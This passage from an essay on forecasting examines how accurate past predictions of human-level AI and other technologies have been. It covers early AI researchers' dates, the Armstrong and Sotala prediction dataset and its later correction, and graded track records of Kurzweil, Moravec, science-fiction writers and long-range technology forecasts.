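None of these predictions came true in time. Minsky's 1961 statement is the hardest to call wrong because he wrote only "may", but he died in 2016 without seeing such a machine.

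Good expressed his uncertainty better than the others. His 1959 guess was twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming anyone succeeded within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he put the cost between $50 million and $5 billion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is well beyond human level. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date moved from 1978 to 1994, and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. AI Impacts notes that he based the 1970 date partly on the number of neurons in the brain and the supply of cheap, fast components. Moravec later developed the same kind of argument in much more detail.

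### The quotation that Minsky denied

Minsky denied making the most extreme prediction credited to him. In 1970, a *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford, quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It also quoted him as expecting the machine to reach genius level a few months later.

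Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said it was "made up". Muehlhauser, who gathered this evidence, found other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never given him a demonstration. The article misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months on its own, but according to Crevier the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

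Minsky's memory of what he did believe is less certain. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of McCarthy saying anything like this is from 1977, and the earliest of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. By then the field had become much more cautious. Minsky's statements from 1967 suggest that he was still quite optimistic in 1970, but they don't justify attributing to him a date he denied giving.

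### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level machines peaked from 1956 to 1973. Some of the first AI researchers thought building such machines might take only a couple of decades. Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then copy the method.

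Other prominent scientists disagreed. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped to organise the first AI conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961, he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. This describes neural networks fairly well, although today's networks run on digital chips.

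John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel discussion in 1961. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy and Minsky did not persuade Pierce, who described himself as no expert on computers.

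A 1972 survey is better evidence of typical opinion in the field. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years and 42% said more than fifty. The fifty years ended in 2022 without such a machine, so the largest group was right and the other two, together well over half of the respondents, were too optimistic. Only about a quarter, though, had expected it as soon as Simon had.

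AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the survey's median answer as fifty years. Most surveys since 2005 have had earlier medians, commonly twenty to forty years. The older survey apparently offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so its median is imprecise. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone in early AI expected quick success.

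Researchers' optimism faded by the mid-1970s, before most of the deadlines in the table had passed, because the work proved harder than they had expected. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

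A second boom followed in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to one narrow task, rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying these systems, and one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Older researchers remembered the 1960s and warned against a repeat, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser used has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and Waltz made one, and all three relied on the growth of computing power.

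### The 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched for AI predictions made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used these 95 to test how reliable such predictions are.

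Few forecasters had named a year and a probability, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each statement to one date. He used the middle of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a person predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline. Because he used the middle of a range, AI "in about 100 years" and AI "within about 100 years" could be recorded fifty years apart, even if the two speakers meant the same thing.

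Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts expected AI in 16 to 25 years in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), as did non-experts in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A common explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for a failed prediction to embarrass the forecaster during their career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had shown no special ability to predict AI, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

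The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The researchers had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at their prediction. The label "expert authority" in that column meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Sixty-two predictions had this label, the same as the supposed number of experts.

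As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, and Darrach was among the "experts". Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He noted that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data.

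Armstrong then compared four groups. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad, humanlike abilities. The last column gives the median year from which the forecasters seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. It comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and other unsuitable entries and added some missing predictions, leaving 65.

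| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, and the people with no connection to AI expected human-level AI much later. The samples are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

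A difference in predicted dates doesn't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to choose that field. The correction therefore removed the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it didn't show that they do.

The tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead still appears in three of the four groups, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The disagreement between forecasters also remains. Predictions fifty years apart were common, and two predictions that far apart can't both be close to the truth. AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters ignore what happens in the field. Most of the predictions came from a single period of about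 twenty years, so the expected wait had limited time to shrink, and a person who is very unsure of the date could reasonably expect a similar wait after some years have passed without success.

### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope to live to see the technology. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched closely. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the idea the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium.

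The original evidence is thin. Maes didn't keep her data. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, but he assumed that everyone would live to 100. The match Maes found could also have been a coincidence. If most of her forecasters were in their forties and expected the technology in about 25 years, their predicted dates would fall near their seventieth birthdays whether or not they were thinking about death.

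The larger dataset doesn't support the law for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the discussion of Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012), Sotala had earlier checked only whether predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 80 years. He found that 31 of 65 did. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did.

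AI Impacts tested the idea another way. If people predicted that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, young forecasters would predict long waits and old forecasters short ones, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for technologies that could directly save the forecaster's life, such as copying a mind into a computer. Human-level AI wouldn't necessarily do that. The result is evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but forecasters may have other motives for predicting an early date, such as attracting attention or funding.

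### Which predictions enter the record

Any collection of past predictions gives too much weight to confident people. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI contained no prediction of how quickly the field would progress. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to write about it, and later writers can't quote a remark like Shannon's "a long way in the future" as a failed deadline. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He hoped people would have fifteen years of working closely with computers before then, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". People quote this far less often than Simon's twenty-year prediction.

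The same bias probably affects more recent data. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who volunteer a public prediction expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar groups. About half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade, and the others roughly agreed with the statements.

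The search for predictions also biased the dataset. Of the 65 predictions in the edited version, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounded the institute that commissioned the search, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute created. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with other contacts would have found quite different predictions.

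The timeline data exclude claims that AI was impossible, because those claims gave no date. Armstrong noted that such claims were common in the early days of computing, and that no prediction in the dataset from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away. Leaving out the strongest sceptics makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

Another distortion arises because a prediction can fail only after its date has passed. The following example slightly simplifies one invented by AI Impacts. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000.

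| Predicted wait | Predictions made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

In the example, people made equal numbers of each kind of prediction, but half of the failures are ten-year predictions. The list of failures therefore makes forecasters look more impatient than they were, although none of them became more cautious or better informed.

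This undermines Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between failed predictions and the whole collection. Failed predictions should have shorter timelines on average even if forecasters' behavior never changes. When the two sets look alike, early and late forecasters probably behaved differently, so the resemblance can't show that they shared the same biases.

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed is wrong, so the failure rate among these predictions is 100% regardless of the forecasters' skill. The rate would be the same even in the year before human-level AI arrived.

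After allowing for all this, some evidence of early overconfidence remains. The edited dataset has six predictions from before 1980, and all six gave a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If early and late forecasters had been alike, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one in 64, or 1.6%. But these are six public statements, mostly by famous men, and Michie's much larger survey shows that many of their colleagues expected a longer wait.

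### Predictions that machines would fail

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined the report as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and found much of it "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus described a repeated pattern of early success and grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and good chess programs to take a long time. He also explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous language, which depends on context, and with recognising objects, which people do largely without conscious thought.

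But he overstated the limits of computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that researchers could do "[n]othing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay.

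How wrong Dreyfus was depends partly on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser, who also admired the report, thinks he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, in which people wrote explicit rules for handling symbols. On that reading his argument holds up well, because later systems overcame many of the problems he described by learning from examples instead. If he meant any digital computer, however it was programmed, as a literal reading suggests, his prediction was wrong.

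Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a critique of AI in 1961, argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation requires intuition. Computer translation is now routine. He also seems to have argued that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that programs had learned to play checkers.

Armstrong and colleagues contrasted Dreyfus with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people spend two months working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these if they chose the group carefully. Armstrong and colleagues argued that the four were the best experts available and that their plan was sensible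 and detailed. Its weakness was an unstated assumption that the brain wastes most of its computing power. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped design, had about nine kilobytes of memory.

Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong" because all the tasks proved far harder than the organisers thought. That is a fair judgement of the organisers' confidence, but their literal prediction is too vague to score because they did not define what counted as a significant advance.

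Dreyfus proved more accurate than the Dartmouth group, though a careful reader in 1965 would have trusted the group over an outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which predictions are reliable, that all the forecasters they studied were overconfident, and that predictions from an explicit model do better than those from an expert's intuition. They advised treating predicted dates for human-level AI as containing little useful information.

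The advice to be less certain is well supported, but the case studies can't show how often outsiders beat experts, because the researchers chose five famous predictions. A philosopher who was wrong about computers in 1965 is less likely to be famous now than one who was largely right. The preference for models rests partly on research in other fields and partly on Kurzweil, whose extrapolations were better than his assessment of his own record.

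Research on expert judgment gives a separate reason to expect poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI get no such practice. They can reduce the problem by dividing the forecast into parts that can be checked sooner, as Moravec did when he predicted the price of computing.

Extrapolating from past trends works only for the parts that depend on steady effort. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which more work and money will reliably accomplish, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has yet had. They treat Moore's law as the best example of grind. Predicting human-level AI from faster chips assumes that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never argued for that assumption. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody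 could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody knew which insights human-level AI would need.

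## How well have the same futurists done on their other predictions?

The people who predicted human-level machines for around 2030 also made hundreds of other predictions, about computers, robots, medicine and daily life, and many of these can already be checked. A good record on them might be a reason to trust the 2030 prediction, which nobody can grade yet. People have studied Ray Kurzweil's record most closely. He says he was right 86% of the time, while outside graders have mostly put the figure between 7% and 42%, depending on which predictions they graded and how strictly.

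### Kurzweil's own score

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true. He argued that the book gave its predictions by decade, so a short delay should not count against them. By the same rule, his 2029 date for human-level machines would still be essentially correct if they arrived a few years late, in the 2030s.

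Kurzweil's earlier count gave an even higher score, 94%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had graded 108 predictions from the book and found 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. The number of predictions changed because a grader must decide where one prediction ends and the next begins.

Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out his failures. One of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to have someone else grade the whole list rather than to trust his own grades. Futurists often give themselves high marks. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by another futurist, reports a similar review of forecasts from the 1990s, in which 66% were graded correct and 22% essentially correct.

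### Three predictions, graded twice

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets, hung devices from their belt loops and wore small iPods as pins. He also mentions health monitors woven into undergarments. A strict grader would mark the prediction false, because a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt, and the undergarments existed but were not common.

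Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that most portable computers would not have keyboards by 2009. He counts this as true by including music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players. A reader in 1999 would probably have thought of laptops, nearly all of which still had keyboards in 2009. Kurzweil replies that the full passage describes devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions. That supports counting phones, but not the ordinary cameras and music players he also includes.

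The third prediction was that there would be computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. One critic marked it false because hardly anyone used them. Here the strict reading favours Kurzweil, since he hadn't said they would be common, and some US Army units had used them for years.

A lenient grader therefore gives him three out of three, and a strict one gives him one out of three. Half credit for the keyboards, because phones were starting to lose them, raises the strict score from 33% to 50%. The prediction that both graders mark correct is also the least informative, because a single working product was enough to make it true.

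Graders also disagree about deadlines and about whether a product must work well enough to use or only exist. Kurzweil counts his prediction of translating telephones as a success because translation apps went on sale for the iPhone and other phones during 2009. Dan Luu, a programmer who published a long review of futurists in 2022, graded a version of the same prediction dated to the early 2000s. He marked it false, partly because the technology was "basically hopeless in 2010".

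Some forecasters now publish two scores for their predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review that includes predictions for the coming year, gives one hit rate that counts only full successes and another that counts partial successes as half.

### What the volunteers found

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people, recruited through LessWrong and Reddit, gave 531 grades. One graded all 172 and another only ten, but each worked through the list in a different random order, so even the short contributions were random samples of the statements.

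In a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong told graders to count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after its target date. They were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, which excludes predictions that make sense only in hindsight. They were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious.

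A second group of volunteers graded statements through Youtopia, a website where they earned points. They could choose which statements to grade, and most statements had only one grader. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements, 34 volunteers and 3,078 grades.

| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Undecided | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
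| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Other reviewers were harsher. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp graded the predictions for 2009 in Forbes and found most wrong. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's score at 10–20%, but added that grading sentence by sentence would raise it.

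The volunteers agreed only moderately. For 2019, the standard deviation of the grades for a single statement averaged 0.97 points. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the five options. The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. These concerned lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The prediction that a human underclass would still exist received the best average grade.

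Splitting the text into statements can raise or lower a forecaster's score. One volunteer, in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, cited Kurzweil's prediction that by 2009 there would be "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. The volunteer had to mark the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads earned 50%. Splitting lowers the score when several statements depend on one technology, because if virtual reality is late, every statement about what people do with it is also wrong.

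Luu objects to adding up all the individual grades, because some volunteers skipped statements. He prefers to average the grades for each statement and round to the nearest point on the scale. With this method, only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 (about 3%) are rated fully true, compared with 12% of the individual grades. The method also lowers the share rated fully false from 52% to 30%, because an average reaches either end of the scale only when nearly everyone agrees. The skipping probably mattered little for 2019, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement and Armstrong got almost the same result without the four who had left gaps.

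### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec's forecasts about robots are more relevant to human-level machine intelligence than Kurzweil's forecasts about jewellery. In the late 1990s, Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart, and compared each generation's mental ability to an animal's.

| Date | Animal | Expected ability | Lenient grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
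| 2010 | Lizard | Simple chores, by following programs | Weakly true | False |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure | Weakly true | False |
| 2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing a task in a simulated world | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| 2040 | Human | Reasoning | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Moravec meant a single robot that could run different programs for different chores, much as a personal computer does, and no such robot was in common use by 2010. A lenient grader can point to robot vacuum cleaners, which had sold in the millions by then and could find their way around a room. By 2020 research robots had learned to grasp unfamiliar objects through practice, but the home robots on sale still did one or two jobs and learned little beyond the layout of the rooms.

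Lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay. In his 2004 account Moravec wrote that the company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by sight, using about a billion operations per second, or "about the brainpower of a guppy by my numbers". By 2009 he estimated that a home computer was about ten times as fast, more than he thought a lizard-like robot needed. So the robots were late even though the hardware for the first stage was ready on time. This counts against his claim that AI improves at the pace of its hardware, and he made the forecast in his own field, where he had decades of experience.

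### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil and Moravec are famous partly for their predictions, so they may not be typical. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), looked for people who had thought seriously about future technology but were famous for something else. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to grade their predictions.

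Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Contractors helped grade hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or either ambiguous or a near miss. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky used only predictions made at least thirty years ahead. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. Counting them all as wrong gives the stricter score in the table.

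| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Stricter score | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to read documents and books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein contradicted himself on the common cold, predicting in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

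Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and concluded that the record as a whole was fine. He was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasts of AI. He argued that these writers guessed casually, while recent AI forecasts involve surveys, long reports and stated probabilities. Even if the AI forecasts were no better than Asimov's, he argued, a roughly even chance of being right would be enough to take them seriously.

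Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the table counts 4 and 5 as difficult. Asimov and Clarke got 42% and 45% of their other predictions right, respectively, and did slightly better on the difficult ones. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. But the top rating was for "prescient" predictions, and people seldom call a failed prediction prescient, so graders who knew the outcome may have rated some predictions as more difficult because they came true.

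Repeating Arb's work gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the grader. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The better model found between 12 and 17 predictions, varying from run to run. In a typical run, ten matched predictions Arb had found, and seven of those ten got the same grade.

### Luu's scores and his account of what works

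Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous at every step. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that some of the statements Arb marked right were not predictions. One was that people "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest, which would have been true whatever happened. Another was a series of questions about computers in professional sport.

For his own study, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. None of them did well, so he added people he remembered as having been accurate.

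| Forecaster | Score | Main method, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 7% (4 of 59) | Extending exponential trends to almost everything |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Great faith in computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum" |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Extending existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% (4.5 of 9) | Detailed knowledge of his own industry |
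| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% (23 of 23) | Betting against other people's rash claims |

Several others, such as Alvin Toffler, made predictions too vague to score. The memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s were also too vague, with no clear dates, but Luu was impressed by how well the executives foresaw the importance of the Web browser.

In Luu's account, the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew most subjects only superficially and didn't study their own mistakes. The better ones knew their field in detail and criticised their own records. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Forecasters who predicted intelligent machines on the basis of cheap computing made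 a similar inference from a price to its consequences.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Luu acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, and they had easier tasks. Yegge made nine predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years. Caplan reported his own score, and Luu points out that Caplan's method can't foresee a big change until it is very likely. Someone who had bet against every early date for human-level machines since 1960 would have won every bet so far, and would keep betting the same way until the year the machines arrived.

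Moravec also fits the pattern imperfectly. He had the detailed knowledge and revised his estimates when they proved wrong, which may be why his hardware forecast did better than Kurzweil's, but his forecasts about robots still failed.

Luu also rejects Karnofsky's argument that recent AI forecasts deserve more trust because they use better methods. His example is Ajeya Cotra's model based on biological anchors. Luu argues that its result depends heavily on the future price of computing, which somebody without deep expertise in chips had guessed, and that adding probabilities to a guess doesn't make it reliable. He was right that a guessed input could make the result wrong, but the error came from the estimated pace of improvement in AI methods, not the price of hardware. That error made Cotra's date too late, whereas Luu suspected the forecasters of excessive optimism.

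### From gadgets to human-level machines

The percentage of predictions that came true means little unless we know how hard they were. Luu notes that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe, such as that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used by 2019. His bold predictions mostly failed, including one from 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. His date for human-level machines is a bold prediction, so his success with safe ones is little reason to trust it.

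Kurzweil's score would be easier to interpret if we knew how other people would have done on the same questions. One reader of Armstrong's posts suggested using Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic who published predictions with dates in 1998, as a control. McMoneagle predicted that most cancers would be curable by 2008 and that computers would typically have 128 megabytes of memory that year. The suggestion is sensible, because if a psychic scored about 42% on equally specific claims, Kurzweil's 42% would be no evidence of skill.

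Most of these predictions also came without probabilities. Being right 42% of the time is a good result for someone who gave each statement a 40% chance, but it shows severe overconfidence in someone who was nearly certain. Karnofsky treats overconfidence as a separate fault from making poor predictions. That is reasonable for judging whether futurists have useful ideas, but less helpful for deciding how much to rely on a single date.

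Predictions about consumer products depend on what people want to buy as well as what engineers can build. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 and seemed to come true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Building a human-level machine depends much less on people's habits, so failures like these are weak evidence about whether anyone can do it.

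His predictions about language software are more relevant. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary use only in the previous few years, about a decade after he expected some of them.

Some readers concluded that what Kurzweil predicts will happen, but later than he says. If everything arrives ten years late, his 2029 date becomes 2039. If everything instead takes twice as long as he expected, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty and the date becomes 2059. Armstrong doubted that any such rule would hold, and expected some of the predictions to be right, some premature and some simply wrong.

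## How accurate are technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Researchers have checked several large collections of technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and the share they found correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from which forecasts they chose and what they counted as correct. Forecasts about computing have done better than most. For forecasts of a measured quantity, such as the cost of a product, researchers have also tested error margins against historical data. The date of a human-level machine is harder to forecast than either, because nobody knows what level of computing power or cost it depends on.

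### Checking old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result for events considered very likely.

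About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could see the trend and work out what it would make possible.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a Brookings Institution book, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. Statements about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged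 0.65.

Several features of the study raised the scores. A technology counted as available if any country had a tested prototype or any company offered it for sale, even if no army used it. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade. They also did not lower the scores for important technologies that nobody predicted, which they consider the study's most serious limitation.

Part of the gap between information and weapons may come from which statements were on the list. The category with the lowest average, 0.50, was weapons aimed at visible targets. It has only nine statements, including two conflicting pairs, and at least one statement in each pair had to be wrong. In the first pair, one forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or on the ground. The second pair conflicts in the same way about laser weapons.

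Fye and colleagues reported a much lower figure in 2013. Only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of those made for shorter periods. They counted a forecast as a success only if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A technology predicted for 20 years ahead therefore had to arrive between year 14 and year 26. If it arrived after ten years, they would count the forecast as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count it as true.

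*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to a wider range of subjects, including population, energy and the economy. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from the firm that had carried out the 2013 study. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and could establish the outcome of 435, of which about 35% succeeded. Among the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded, compared with 14% in the 2013 study. Since the firm and the rule were the same, the choice of documents probably explains much of the difference.

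The predicted dates in Mullins's study were about as likely to be too late as too early. This is some evidence against the conclusion of some of Kurzweil's readers that predicted technologies generally do arrive, but later than forecast.

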